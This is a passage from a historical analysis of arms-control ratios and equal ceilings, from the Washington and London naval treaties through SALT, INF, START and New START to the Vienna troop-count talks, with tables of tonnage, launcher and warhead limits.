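The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number. No warship other than a capital ship or aircraft carrier could exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches. Hughes proposed limiting submarines to 90,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 54,000 for Japan, and later lowered the proposed limit for the two larger navies to 60,000, but the conference agreed to neither proposal, according to Hansard's *Great Powers Submarine Tonnage*.

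Navies soon began building "treaty cruisers" of the maximum size allowed, with 8-inch guns. France and Japan in particular used cruisers and submarines to make up for their smaller allowance of capital ships, according to Pen & Sword's *Warships After London*. Britain laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage as the American and Japanese navies combined. Congress authorised eight large cruisers but funded only two.

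In 1927 the three powers met in Geneva to limit these other ships. President Calvin Coolidge expected that a second-level delegation could extend the 1922 ratio to them. Britain wanted to keep 70 cruisers and insisted on having more than anyone else. The British and Americans also quarrelled over how large and how heavily armed a cruiser should be, which led officials to look for a common "yardstick" two years later. Japan wanted 70 per cent, and before the talks the American admiral Hilary Jones threatened it with an arms race backed by "unlimited wealth" if it did not accept 60. The talks ended without an agreement, and neither Coolidge nor the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, tried to rescue them.

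### The London terms of 1930

The Depression made naval savings attractive again, and the three governments sent senior civilians to a new conference in London in 1930. Kato Kanji, now chief of the Japanese naval staff, campaigned for a 10:10:7 ratio in auxiliary ships, meaning cruisers, destroyers and submarines. An American senator, David Reed, and a Japanese ambassador, Tsuneo Matsudaira, worked out a compromise that set a different ratio for each class. These are the tonnages in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, with Japan's share worked out from them:

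| Class | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (guns above 6.1 inches) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60.2% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70.0% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70.3% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| All four classes | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.8% |

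The American total for these classes, 526,200 tons, is almost the same as the American limit for capital ships in 1922. The first treaty had therefore set no limit on ships that together weighed about as much as the capital ships it covered.

Japan's total tonnage fell 1,290 tons short of 70 per cent of the American total, a gap of less than one destroyer. The main dispute was over heavy cruisers, which admirals on both sides thought essential in battle. Japan was 17,600 tons short of 70 per cent in that class, or nearly two ships.

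The negotiators softened the heavy-cruiser limit by delaying American construction. The United States could have 18 heavy cruisers and Japan 12, but the Americans agreed not to complete their last three before 1936, 1937 and 1938 respectively. If each American ship was 10,000 tons, Japan would have 72 per cent of American tonnage in 1935, 68 in 1936, 64 in 1937 and 60 in 1938. The treaty was due to expire at the end of 1936, when Japan would still have more than two-thirds of American tonnage. The powers also agreed to meet again in 1935 and that nothing in the treaty would prejudice their positions there, so Reed and Matsudaira had in effect left the argument over 60 per cent to the next conference.

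Britain and the United States settled their quarrel over cruisers in a similar way. The United States could build more heavy cruisers than Britain, or exchange up to three of them for light cruisers, at 15,166 tons per ship. If it exchanged all three, its total cruiser tonnage would be within two tons of Britain's 339,000.

The treaty also required the United States to dispose of three battleships, Britain five and Japan one, which left them with 15, 15 and 9, exactly the 5:5:3 ratio. If one of the three powers felt threatened by new ships built by a country outside the agreement, it could raise its own limit after telling the others why, and they could then raise theirs in proportion.

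Kato Kanji told his government that Japan needed a full 70 per cent in cruisers for its honour and safety. The prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, answered that failing to reach a treaty would start an arms race Japan could not win. The American secretary of state hinted that the United States and Britain would sign without Japan if it refused. Hamaguchi prevailed after Emperor Hirohito told him to make every effort to conclude a treaty, and he needed the emperor's help again to get it ratified. Six weeks after ratification, a gunman shot Hamaguchi, who died after months of illness.

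### Germany accepts a ratio and Japan rejects one

In June 1935 Britain signed a separate agreement that let Germany build a fleet of up to 35 per cent of the British Commonwealth's tonnage. The limit for submarines was 45 per cent, and Germany reserved the right to claim parity. Germany accepted a much lower ratio than the one Japan was rejecting because the peace treaty of 1919 had allowed it only a small coastal navy without submarines. The 35 per cent limit therefore let Germany expand, whereas Japan was already near its limits. The agreement shows that a state will sign a low ratio while it has room to grow beneath it. It provides little evidence of whether the state will accept the ratio once its fleet reaches the limit, because Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939, before the German fleet had reached 35 per cent.

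In a November 1934 speech reported in the Press Association's *No Ratios*, Japan's ambassador, Hirosi Saito, called ratios inappropriate and proposed a common upper limit for all navies. The following month he gave notice that Japan would leave the Washington treaty, which would therefore end after 31 December 1936. His accompanying note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, described his government's aim as "the discontinuance of the ratio system" and the abolition or strictest possible limitation of aggressive warships.

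Saito also offered to scrap half the Japanese navy in return for a common limit, according to the newspaper report *Full Security*. Applied to the battleship limits, the offer would have required Japan to give up 157,500 tons and the United States 367,500, or 70 per cent of its allowance. Washington and London refused the common limit, and the Japanese delegation left the second London conference on 15 January 1936.

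Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty that March without Japan or Italy. It had no ratios or total tonnages, so no government had to accept a lower rank to sign, but each could build as many ships as it liked. In NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, the three governments limited the size and guns of individual ships and promised to give each other at least four months' notice before laying one down. They agreed on a 14-inch limit for battleship guns, but only if every signatory of the 1922 treaty accepted it by April 1937. Japan did not, so the limit went back to 16 inches. The three governments could also exceed the treaty's limits if a country outside it built larger ships.

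### Why the ratios collapsed

Resentment of a lower rank explains why Japan was demanding parity by 1934. Its admirals had calculated that 70 per cent was enough to win a battle near home, and in 1930 Japan had come within a quarter of a percentage point of that figure overall. The U.S. Naval Institute's history concludes that years of bargaining had turned navies into measures of status as well as safety. But resentment cannot explain the timing, since Japan had accepted the same rank in 1922 and kept to it for over a decade. The demand may also have been partly strategic, because admirals who feared a growing American fleet had good military reasons to ask for as many ships as they could get.

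The powers kept building ships that the 1922 treaty did not cover, so the battleship ratio became a poorer measure of their relative strength each year and they had to keep negotiating. That building does not explain the final break, which came after the 1930 treaty had limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines too. The lack of a cap on cruisers may even have helped to keep Japan in the system during the 1920s, because its navy could use them to offset its 60 per cent ratio in battleships. The most violent dispute in Tokyo came when the 1930 treaty limited cruisers.

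Changes in Japanese politics best explain the timing. Kato Tomosaburo became prime minister and built up a pro-treaty faction in the navy, but he died in 1923. The historian Sadao Asada regards him as the navy's last effective leader, according to a Japan Society review. The naval staff, which wanted a larger fleet, then began to fight the navy ministry, which wanted to keep to the treaties. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) traces how opposition grew through the apparently calm 1920s and became open over the London treaty. Kato Kanji, who opposed that treaty, lost the fight in 1930 but went on to drive treaty supporters out of influential posts. Japan also invaded Manchuria and left the League of Nations, so its leaders had less reason to value good relations with Washington.

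Politics and rank were connected, however. The anti-treaty faction formed around the refusal of Japan's request for 70 per cent, and the navy's two factions argued their cases through friendly journalists from 1922 onwards, according to *Return to great power competition*. A moderate government could accept the ratio, but its opponents could use it against the government in every public debate. Japanese politics also cannot explain the choices of the United States and Britain. In 1935 neither Franklin Roosevelt nor Stanley Baldwin put his own prestige behind the talks, and both governments had other plans if the talks failed. Leaders who had cut naval spending in the 1920s to restore prosperity had also come to see shipbuilding as a way to create it.

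Another explanation is that the ratio no longer matched the balance of power, but the evidence is mixed. The United States had been slow to build the cruisers its limits allowed, so Japan's real position was often better than the agreed ratio. That advantage began to disappear when Roosevelt persuaded Congress to approve more than a hundred ships, even though the United States was building within its limits. Yet a ratio of 60 per cent was still generous to Japan given its industrial capacity. Changes in power therefore better explain why Washington and London were calm about a race they expected to win than why Japan chose one.

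The fortification clause's ban on building island bases was also becoming less valuable to Japan, because the American fleet could operate more easily without them. American officers had responded to the loss of forward bases by developing longer-range submarines and relying more on aircraft carriers, and the new ships had twice the range of earlier ones. Japan still wanted the ban, but when Britain proposed renewing it in 1936 as a separate agreement, Davis refused to discuss it, because the United States had granted it only as part of a settlement that Japan had left.

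## How did the nuclear powers settle on equal ceilings?

The first American and Soviet limits on long-range nuclear missiles were unequal. President Richard Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against missiles and allowed each side two sites. The Interim Agreement limited offensive missiles for five years and allowed the Soviet Union several hundred more launchers than the United States.

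### The unequal freeze of 1972

The Interim Agreement was a freeze with a replacement rule. Neither side could start new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, although each could finish those under construction. Each could add launchers on submarines, up to a maximum, if it dismantled the same number of older ones. The text and official commentary in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) give these figures:

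| Missile launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| On submarines, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Total at the start | 1,710 | about 2,358 |
| On submarines, maximum after replacement | 710 | 950 |

The agreement contains no figure for land-based missiles. It froze whatever each side had, so the Soviet number was an American estimate. NATO (1973) gave the Soviet total as 2,359, one more than its parts add up to. With either total, the Soviet Union was allowed 38 per cent more launchers than the United States.

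The Soviet Union also had more room to build. According to an American intelligence estimate hosted on The Black Vault, a document archive, the Soviet Union had 516 operational submarine launchers on 1 October 1972. It could therefore add 434 by finishing submarines under construction and retiring older missiles, while the United States could add 54.

American negotiators accepted these terms partly because the freeze did not stop anything the United States was doing. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which a private website attributes to the office of Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, reports that the United States had no plans for more land-based missiles and would have no new missile submarine before 1978. The Soviet Union was building eight or nine submarines a year. At that rate, it could have had 80 to 85 modern submarines with more than 1,000 missiles in five years,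 compared with the 62 submarines and 950 missiles that the agreement allowed.

The United States also led in weapons that the agreement did not count. It was fitting its missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, which would raise the number of warheads on its Minuteman land-based missiles from about 1,100 to 2,100. It had about 450 B-52 bombers, compared with roughly 190 Soviet heavy bombers, and it also had aircraft at forward bases in Europe. According to the notes, the Soviet side had rejected cuts that would bring both sides to the same numerical levels, particularly because of the American lead in warheads.

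Supporters and critics of the deal used different baselines. The notes advised officials to compare the agreement with what they would face without one. A contemporary analysis in the archive of the National Institute for Public Policy (2022) objected that this comparison ignored the forces that existed when the talks began. The talks began in 1969, when the Soviet Union still had fewer launchers than the United States. The agreement confirmed a large relative loss for the United States since then, but prevented the larger loss forecast for 1977.

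The notes also anticipated a more serious objection, that the Soviet Union could catch up in multiple warheads while the United States could not catch up in launchers. The American advantages outside the agreement came partly from having a technology first, whereas the Soviet advantage was written into the limits. James Schlesinger, then director of the CIA, made much the same point to Nixon in 1973, saying that the agreements had slowed the expansion of Soviet forces but left Moscow free to improve its weapons, according to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*.

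### The Jackson amendment

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who distrusted the Soviet Union, argued that the Moscow agreements froze the United States at a four-to-one disadvantage in the total load its missiles could carry. In a statement published by the U.S. State Department, he predicted that the agreements would speed up a technological arms race instead of curbing it.

Jackson could not stop the accords, which only two senators opposed, so he set out to shape the next treaty. His amendment asked the president to seek a treaty that "would not limit the United States to levels of intercontinental strategic forces inferior" to the Soviet limits. The Senate adopted it by 56 votes to 35 on 14 September 1972, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress*, though the arms control scholar Michael Krepon dates the vote to 11 September in Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009).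 The amended resolution became law on 30 September as the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 92-448* (1972), which also endorsed a Soviet-American declaration that based the two countries' security interests on "the principle of equality".

The amendment only "urges and requests", so it did not bind Nixon or his successors. It mattered because a full treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, whereas the Interim Agreement, as an executive agreement, had needed only a majority in each house. Thirty-four senators could block a treaty, and 56 had voted for equality.

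Jackson never settled on what had to be equal, as the remarks Krepon collected from the debate show. On 3 August Jackson asked for the same number of land-based and sea-based missiles. On 11 August he wanted equal launchers, adjusted for the load the missiles could carry, and on 7 September he included bombers. Counting bombers helped the United States because it could then reach an equal total without building more missiles. Adjusting for load also helped it, because the Soviet Union would have had to give up launchers or large missiles. Krepon thinks Jackson wanted leverage over the next negotiation and a basis for criticising its outcome, aims that a loose standard served better than a precise one.

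### Vladivostok

According to a U.S. Defense Department history, Kissinger asked whether the United States could offer the Soviet Union an "edge" in total launchers in return for an American advantage in launchers with multiple warheads. Schlesinger, by then secretary of defense, dismissed the idea because he thought a lead in multiple warheads was worthless if American missiles lacked accuracy and carrying capacity. An unequal exchange would also have had to win over the senators who had voted with Jackson.

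Ford and Brezhnev agreed on equal ceilings at Vladivostok in November 1974. Each side could have 2,400 strategic delivery vehicles (long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers), of which 1,320 could carry multiple warheads. Their joint statement, in the papers of the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, promised only "a certain agreed aggregate number" for both sides until the end of 1985. The figures appear in a November 1975 draft treaty in the library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*. By then the two governments were stuck on cruise missiles and on whether to count the Soviet Backfire bomber, and American officials proposed leaving both unlimited for the time being.

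The Vladivostok total counted bombers, which the Interim Agreement had left out, so the United States could reach equality without matching the Soviet Union missile for missile. The total excluded British and French nuclear forces and the American weapons in Europe. In return, the Soviet Union kept its allowance of about 300 very large missiles, a class the United States did not have.

Edwin Firmage and David Henry, two lawyers writing in 1975, thought the new ceiling on launchers limited the wrong thing. In *Vladivostok and Beyond*, they calculated that the Soviet Union could stay within the limits while replacing 1,320 of its 1,410 single-warhead land-based missiles with larger ones carrying several warheads each. This could raise its land-based warheads from 1,410 to 6,700 or more. The American lead in warheads balanced the Soviet lead in missile size, so an equal ceiling on launchers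 could leave the United States behind.

### What SALT II would have cut

President Jimmy Carter wanted lower levels than Ford had accepted, but Brezhnev resisted discarding a package that had taken so long to negotiate, according to the U.S. State Department. The SALT II treaty, which Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, kept the ceiling of 2,400 but lowered it to 2,250 from January 1981. Each side could choose its own mix of missile launchers and bombers within that ceiling. Up to 1,200 of these could be launchers for missiles with multiple warheads, with no more than 820 of them on land, according to the treaty text published by the American Presidency Project. The limit of 1,320 now covered these launchers plus bombers that carried long-range cruise missiles.

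The two governments exchanged figures for their own forces with the treaty, so its effect is easy to work out:

| Counted item | United States, 1979 | Soviet Union, 1979 | Ceiling for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,283 | 2,504 | 2,250 from 1981 |
| Missile launchers with multiple warheads | 1,046 | 752 | 1,200 |
| Land-based launchers with multiple warheads | 550 | 608 | 820 |

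The treaty would have required the Soviet Union to remove 254 launchers or bombers, a tenth of its total, and the United States to remove 33. The United States could have removed bombers already in storage, which the treaty also counted. Both sides could still have added launchers with multiple warheads, the kind that worried critics most. The United States had room for 154 more and the Soviet Union for 448.

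The treaty addressed part of Firmage and Henry's complaint. Neither side could put more warheads on an existing type of land-based missile than it had already tested, and each could introduce only one new type, carrying at most ten warheads. But 820 missiles with ten warheads each would carry 8,200, more than the total that had alarmed the two lawyers.

The Heritage Foundation's *SALT II* (1979), a collection of quotations from both sides, quotes Paul Nitze, a former SALT negotiator, objecting that the limits were "so high as to have nothing to do with effective arms control". Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, answered that planned American strategic forces would cost about $50 billion over five years with the treaty and $60 to $80 billion without it. The legal scholar Eugene Rostow doubted the saving, arguing that a limit on numbers would push the Soviet Union to build better weapons,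 which the United States would have to match. Brown's figures were illustrative forecasts from an administration that needed votes, though he claimed only that spending would rise more slowly.

Equal ceilings did not persuade the Senate to approve the treaty. Papers Past's *S.A.L.T. push in Senate* reports that Howard Baker, the Republican leader, was among the senators who said they could not support it as it stood. Edward Rowny, a general who had represented the American military at the talks, testified that the United States would lose "essential equivalence" because the treaty did not stop the Soviet build-up. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate to delay, and it never voted.

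Both governments nevertheless said they would respect the limits if the other did. President Ronald Reagan renounced them in May 1986 and accused the Soviet Union of violations, but neither side went far past them afterwards. According to *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)*, a page by NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, the United States was 61 over the 1,320 limit at the end of 1989. The Soviet Union was within that limit and the smaller ones but above the total of 2,250, which it had never been legally bound to reach. In 1990 it reported 2,484 launchers and bombers, almost the same as in 1979, while American officials put the figure at 2,580.

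Defenders of parity had promised predictability, and both sides got it in launchers but not in warheads. When the two governments next exchanged figures, for September 1990, the Soviet Union declared 6,612 warheads on its land-based missiles, close to the 6,700 that Firmage and Henry had warned of.

### Equal numbers and the danger of a first strike

Suppose two states each have 1,000 missiles in fixed silos, with one warhead per missile, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a silo. Neither can disarm the other, because destroying 1,000 silos takes 2,000 warheads and each state has only 1,000. If both put ten warheads on each missile, the totals are still equal, but now 200 missiles carry enough warheads to destroy all 1,000 of the other side's. Whoever fires first keeps 800 missiles and leaves the other with none, so in a crisis each would have reason to fear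 waiting.

According to the U.S. Defense Department's history, American officials feared that a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles could destroy the land-based American force in a surprise attack. Submarines at sea would have survived, which made an attack far less attractive than the example implies. The example still shows why parity is a poor measure of safety, since two equal forces can be stable or dangerous depending on whether each would survive an attack by the other. Equal ceilings on launchers may even have encouraged the dangerous kind of parity, because a state with a limited number of launchers gets more from each by adding warheads.

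### Equality at zero

In 1981 Reagan proposed a different equal limit for the intermediate-range missiles in Europe. He offered to cancel the deployment of 572 new American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own, many of which were already in place. The Soviet Union refused at first, and the United States began deploying its missiles in late 1983. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, both countries gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

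By the middle of 1991, equal limits had required the Soviet Union to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. These counts exaggerate how lopsided the bargain was, because American missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet territory within minutes, while the Soviet missiles in this class threatened American allies and could not reach most of the United States. In return for giving up more weapons, the Soviet government removed a direct threat to its own territory.

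A limit of zero also ranked neither side above the other, left no room to build up to a ceiling, and made cheating easier to identify, because any missile of the banned type was a violation. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. American officials also complained that China, which had never been a party, was free to build such missiles.

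### Lower ceilings on warheads

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of July 1991 limited warheads as well as launchers. Each side could have 1,600 launchers and bombers carrying 6,000 warheads, as the treaty's own rules counted them. The figures that the parties declared for September 1990 show a real cut:

| | United States, 1990 | Soviet Union, 1990 | Limit for each | American cut | Soviet cut |
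|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers and bombers | 2,246 | 2,500 | 1,600 | 646 | 900 |
| Counted warheads | 10,563 | 10,271 | 6,000 | 4,563 | 4,271 |

Some of the equal limits constrained only one side in practice. Each party could have 1,540 warheads on very large missiles, but only the Soviet Union had such missiles, and it had to halve its force of 308 to comply. The Soviet Union broke up before the treaty took effect, and Russia inherited the limits. Russia would probably have had to scrap much of this force anyway as its economy shrank, so its reductions were probably not all due to the treaty.

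New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in April 2010, lowered the ceilings to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also capped launchers and bombers, deployed or not, at 800. When the treaty took effect in February 2011, the United States declared 1,800 warheads on 882 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia declared 1,537 on 521, already below both limits. The United States therefore had to remove 182 deployed missiles and bombers, while Russia could have added 179.

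Russia did not use that room to build up. When the limits became binding in February 2018, it declared 527 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,444 warheads. Its warhead count had risen to almost 1,800 in 2016 as it brought in new missiles before retiring old ones. The Russian case weakens the criticism that a ceiling above existing forces leads to a build-up. Such a ceiling permits one, but a state also needs the money and the motive, as the Soviet Union had in the 1970s.

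### Bargaining chips and the price of votes

Equal limits gave governments a reason to build weapons that they might later give up. The clearest early case is Safeguard, the American missile defence system. According to briefing notes attributed to Kissinger's office, a four-site version tended to win support in Congress only as a "bargaining chip", and the full system could not have passed. The United States then accepted a limit of two sites in exchange for the same limit on the Soviet Union, which was producing its own defences. The United States made a good bargain by giving up something that Congress was unlikely to fund.

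The missiles that NATO sent to Europe in 1983 were also eventually traded away. But the allies first paid to build and deploy them, through four years of protest and broken-off talks, without knowing whether the Soviet government would give up its own. Other weapons were never traded. Kissinger had encouraged work on long-range cruise missiles partly as a bargaining chip, but by 1975 they were one of the disputes holding up SALT II. Multiple warheads were not traded either. According to the notes, Washington tried to negotiate limits on them in SALT I, but the two sides could not agree on what to restrict or how to check it. Once both sides had them, they became the main threat to each other's silos.

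A weapons programme can also win support at home for an arms agreement. Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1972, was deeply concerned by the unequal numbers in SALT I. He recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The United States and SALT* (1979) that he supported the accords because Nixon had firmly committed to modernising American forces. The briefing notes asked Congress for "strong support" for a new submarine and a new bomber alongside the agreements. Senator Edmund Muskie found this perverse. In a speech in the Congressional Record, he argued that the limit on missile defences had largely removed the reason for new offensive weapons, many of which were designed to get through those defences. Almost forty years later, Obama's administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex while it sought votes for New START.

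The Senate's record does not show that equal limits were necessary or sufficient for approval. The unequal SALT I accords passed with two dissenting votes, and the equal SALT II treaty never reached a vote. The treaties that passed afterwards all had equal limits. INF passed by 93 to 5, START I by 93 to 6 and New START by 71 to 26, six votes more than it needed. This pattern fits the defenders' claim that equality made treaties ratifiable, but it also fits the narrower claim that no president after 1972 dared to submit unequal limits. Relations with Moscow seem to have mattered more than the terms. SALT II failed as relations collapsed, while INF and START I passed as they improved. Both of those treaties also required the Soviet Union to cut more launchers or missiles than the United States.

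### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier, which ended inspections and exchanges of data, but said it would keep to the numerical limits. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe them for one more year if the United States did the same. When the treaty lapsed, President Donald Trump called for a new, modernised treaty instead of an extension. That month his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said arms control now had to include China. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

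China's foreign ministry expressed regret at the treaty's expiry but said in February 2026 that China's nuclear forces were not on the same scale as those of the United States and Russia, and that it would not join disarmament talks at that stage. China has long argued that the two countries with the largest arsenals should make deep cuts first.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2025 China had about 600 warheads, most of them in storage, while the United States and Russia each had more than 3,000 in their military stockpiles. A common ceiling at the New START limit of 1,550 deployed warheads would let China build far beyond its current arsenal, which Washington does not want. A ceiling of 600 would suit China but require the United States and Russia to cut more than 60 per cent from the New START limit. A freeze or a fixed ratio would write China's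 lower rank into the treaty, as the naval ratios did for Japan.

China's objection is reasonable given the numbers, but it also lets China keep building. The same institute put the Chinese arsenal at 320 warheads in 2020, so it nearly doubled in five years while China refused to discuss limits. The longer this growth continues, the weaker the objection based on arsenal size becomes, and the easier a common ceiling would be to set.

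A third party creates a problem that equal ceilings cannot solve. If the United States, Russia and China each had 1,000 warheads, each would match either rival but have only half as many as the two combined. American planners who fear facing Russia and China at once could reasonably ask for more. Russia and China could make the same request, and no set of ceilings would let all three countries match their two rivals combined.

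## How do rivals strike a balance when their forces cannot be compared?

A limit on launchers counts a heavy missile and a light one the same. A state that fears falling behind cares about strength rather than numbers, so negotiators have sometimes looked for a way to measure each weapon's real value and balance the totals. Britain and the United States tried this for cruisers in 1929.

### The cruiser yardstick

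Of the 70 cruisers Britain wanted at the failed Geneva talks of 1927, 15 were to be heavy cruisers with 8-inch guns and 55 light ones with 6-inch guns, according to *Peace and Disarmament*, a history of the interwar conferences. Britain could make do with small ships because it had bases along its trade routes. The United States had few bases and wanted 25 heavy cruisers with long range, within a total of at most 400,000 tons. The British programme far exceeded that total.

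In February 1929 Admiral Hilary Jones, who had been a delegate at Geneva, raised the idea of a formula that would state the value of a light cruiser as a fraction of a new heavy one. *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (Braisted, 1991) describes how Hugh Gibson, an American ambassador, proposed such a formula to a League of Nations commission that April. The commission adjourned without debating it, and Time reported that neither Britain nor Japan had asked to see the details.

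Interest revived when Ramsay MacDonald became Britain's prime minister in June. In a telegram of 11 July, the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, proposed measuring each ship by its displacement, guns and age (State Department, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes)*, 1929). He left out speed and armour because he thought they depended on the other three, and he did not expect the result to be "a mathematical nicety". In another telegram later that month, he suggested taking a new 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns as the standard, so that the two governments would only have to agree on the discounts for smaller guns and greater age (State Department). MacDonald wrote that they could do little without the yardstick, which he hoped was "being hurried" (State Department).

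The simplest version of such a formula multiplies a ship's tonnage by a value for its guns and a value for its age. Jones valued a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun, because crews could load the smaller gun by hand and fire it faster. He thought a cruiser at the end of its 20-year life was worth 60 per cent of a new one. The General Board, a committee of senior officers that advised the navy secretary, said 50 per cent. An old 7,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns would therefore count as about 4,000 tons with Jones's age value and 3,400 with the board's. Across 100,000 tons of such ships, the two American estimates would differ by 9,600 tons, or nearly one heavy cruiser.

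The gun value mattered even more. The 192,200 tons of light cruisers that Britain eventually received would count as 184,500 tons at Jones's 0.96. An officer who valued the heavier gun more highly might have chosen 0.8, which would reduce them to 153,800. The difference is about three heavy cruisers, which was all that still divided the two governments by September 1929. Britain had come down to 50 cruisers totaling 339,000 tons and would accept 18 American heavy cruisers, while the General Board insisted on 21.

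No experiment could show whether 0.96 or 0.8 was right, and the Americans kept their own values secret from the British all summer. The General Board had warned that the gun and age values were subjective and that tonnage limits for each category were more dependable. On 11 September President Hoover spent much of a White House meeting arguing with the board over whether Britain had abandoned the yardstick. Stimson later recalled that Jones had called the yardstick camouflage. Stimson remarked on its "futility" at the London conference the following February.

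A light cruiser was worth more to Britain, which could refuel it at nearby bases, than to the United States, so no single value could be right for both countries. MacDonald also feared that Japan would raise its own claims if the Americans took more than 18 heavy cruisers, a problem that no formula for comparing British and American ships could have solved.

The London treaty of 1930 replaced the formula with separate tonnage limits for heavy and light cruisers. The rates at which negotiators traded one type for the other departed from the experts' values. When the American delegation gave up three heavy cruisers, or 30,000 tons, it raised its claim for new light cruisers by 35,000 tons, a rate of 1.17 light tons per heavy ton. The treaty's rate for any further heavy cruisers, which served to equalize the American and British totals, was 1.52. Jones's gun value implied a rate of 1.04.

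The yardstick was still useful because it let both governments announce that they accepted parity before they had agreed what parity meant, and Braisted credits it with bringing them to fresh negotiations. Britain also cut its claim from 70 cruisers to 50, though MacDonald's government was keener on disarmament than its predecessor and might have done so without the yardstick.

### Missiles, bombers and agreed values

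The nuclear powers had a harder comparison to make, because Soviet land-based missiles were larger than American ones but less accurate. As a rule of thumb, analysts estimate a warhead's power to destroy a missile silo by raising its explosive yield to the power of two-thirds and dividing by the square of its typical miss distance. By this measure, a warhead becomes four times as effective if its yield increases eightfold or its miss distance halves. Negotiators could in theory have traded size against accuracy at that rate, but only a missile's owner knew its accuracy well. Each side could estimate the size of the other's missiles from test flights and satellite pictures, but a new guidance system could change their accuracy without any visible sign.

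The treaties never combined throw weight and accuracy. START I capped the total throw weight of each side's missiles at 3,600 tonnes. The Soviet Union then had about 6,600 tonnes and the United States about 2,400, so the equal limit required the Soviet Union to cut nearly half its throw weight and the United States to cut none. The treaty did not limit accuracy.

American aircraft at bases near the Soviet Union were also hard to value. A fighter-bomber in West Germany could carry a nuclear weapon to Soviet territory, but its main job might be to attack tanks, and nobody could say how many intercontinental missiles it was worth. At Vladivostok, the two governments left the aircraft out of the total instead of trying to work this out.

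For weapons that the treaties did count, negotiators agreed to count by type. SALT II counted a launcher as one for multiple-warhead missiles if its type had ever launched such a missile, whatever missile it held at the time. START I assigned each missile type a fixed number of warheads, and inspectors could examine a few missiles each year to check that none carried more.

START I counted bombers as carrying far fewer warheads than they could. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, even if it could carry a dozen or more bombs and short-range missiles. The first 150 American bombers with long-range cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each, although they could carry up to 20. Soviet bombers of this kind counted as eight and could carry up to 16. So 150 American bombers with 3,000 cruise missiles would have counted as only 1,500 of the 6,000 warheads the treaty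 allowed.

Both governments knew that these values did not measure firepower accurately. They accepted them partly because bombers are poor weapons for a surprise attack, since they take hours to arrive and must get past air defences. The low count gave each side a reason to keep more of its force on bombers. An index of destructive power would have ignored the bomber's limitations or started a new argument over how to weigh them. Inspectors also did not need to look inside every aircraft, because each one's count depended on its type.

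### The troop count in Vienna

The talks on Central Europe dealt mainly with military manpower, which looks much easier to count. The CIA paper *Intelligence and the MBFR Talks* called it the principal "currency" of the negotiations. By 1978 the Warsaw Pact had accepted NATO's proposed common ceiling of about 700,000 ground troops on each side, but only if NATO accepted the Pact's count of its own forces.

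*Negotiating European Security* (Brady, 1981) explains why NATO would not. The Pact had declared 805,000 ground troops in the area as of January 1976, and Western estimates were more than 150,000 higher. On the Pact's figures, it needed to withdraw 105,000 soldiers to reach the ceiling, not many more than the 91,000 that NATO would withdraw. On Western figures, it needed to withdraw more than 260,000. The two sides had agreed on the rule but still differed by more than 150,000 soldiers on how many the Pact had to withdraw.

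Some of the gap may have come from different counting rules. NATO counted everyone in an army uniform as a ground soldier, while the Pact counted everyone who did work normally assigned to ground forces. A soldier who repaired roads, for example, could appear in NATO's total but not in the Pact's. New figures in 1980 showed a gap of about the same size. NATO asked for numbers division by division to find the cause. The Pact answered that NATO was using the dispute to learn how Eastern forces were organised, and could not promise that more detail would settle anything.

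The parties also disagreed about whether to limit troops by alliance or by country. NATO wanted one ceiling for each alliance, so that if Belgium or Britain cut its army, another member could make up the difference. The Pact wanted national ceilings, because West Germany supplied nearly half of NATO's troops in the area and was the member best able to add more. In 1979 the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, suggested that no country should supply more than half of its alliance's total. The Pact proposed something similar a year later.

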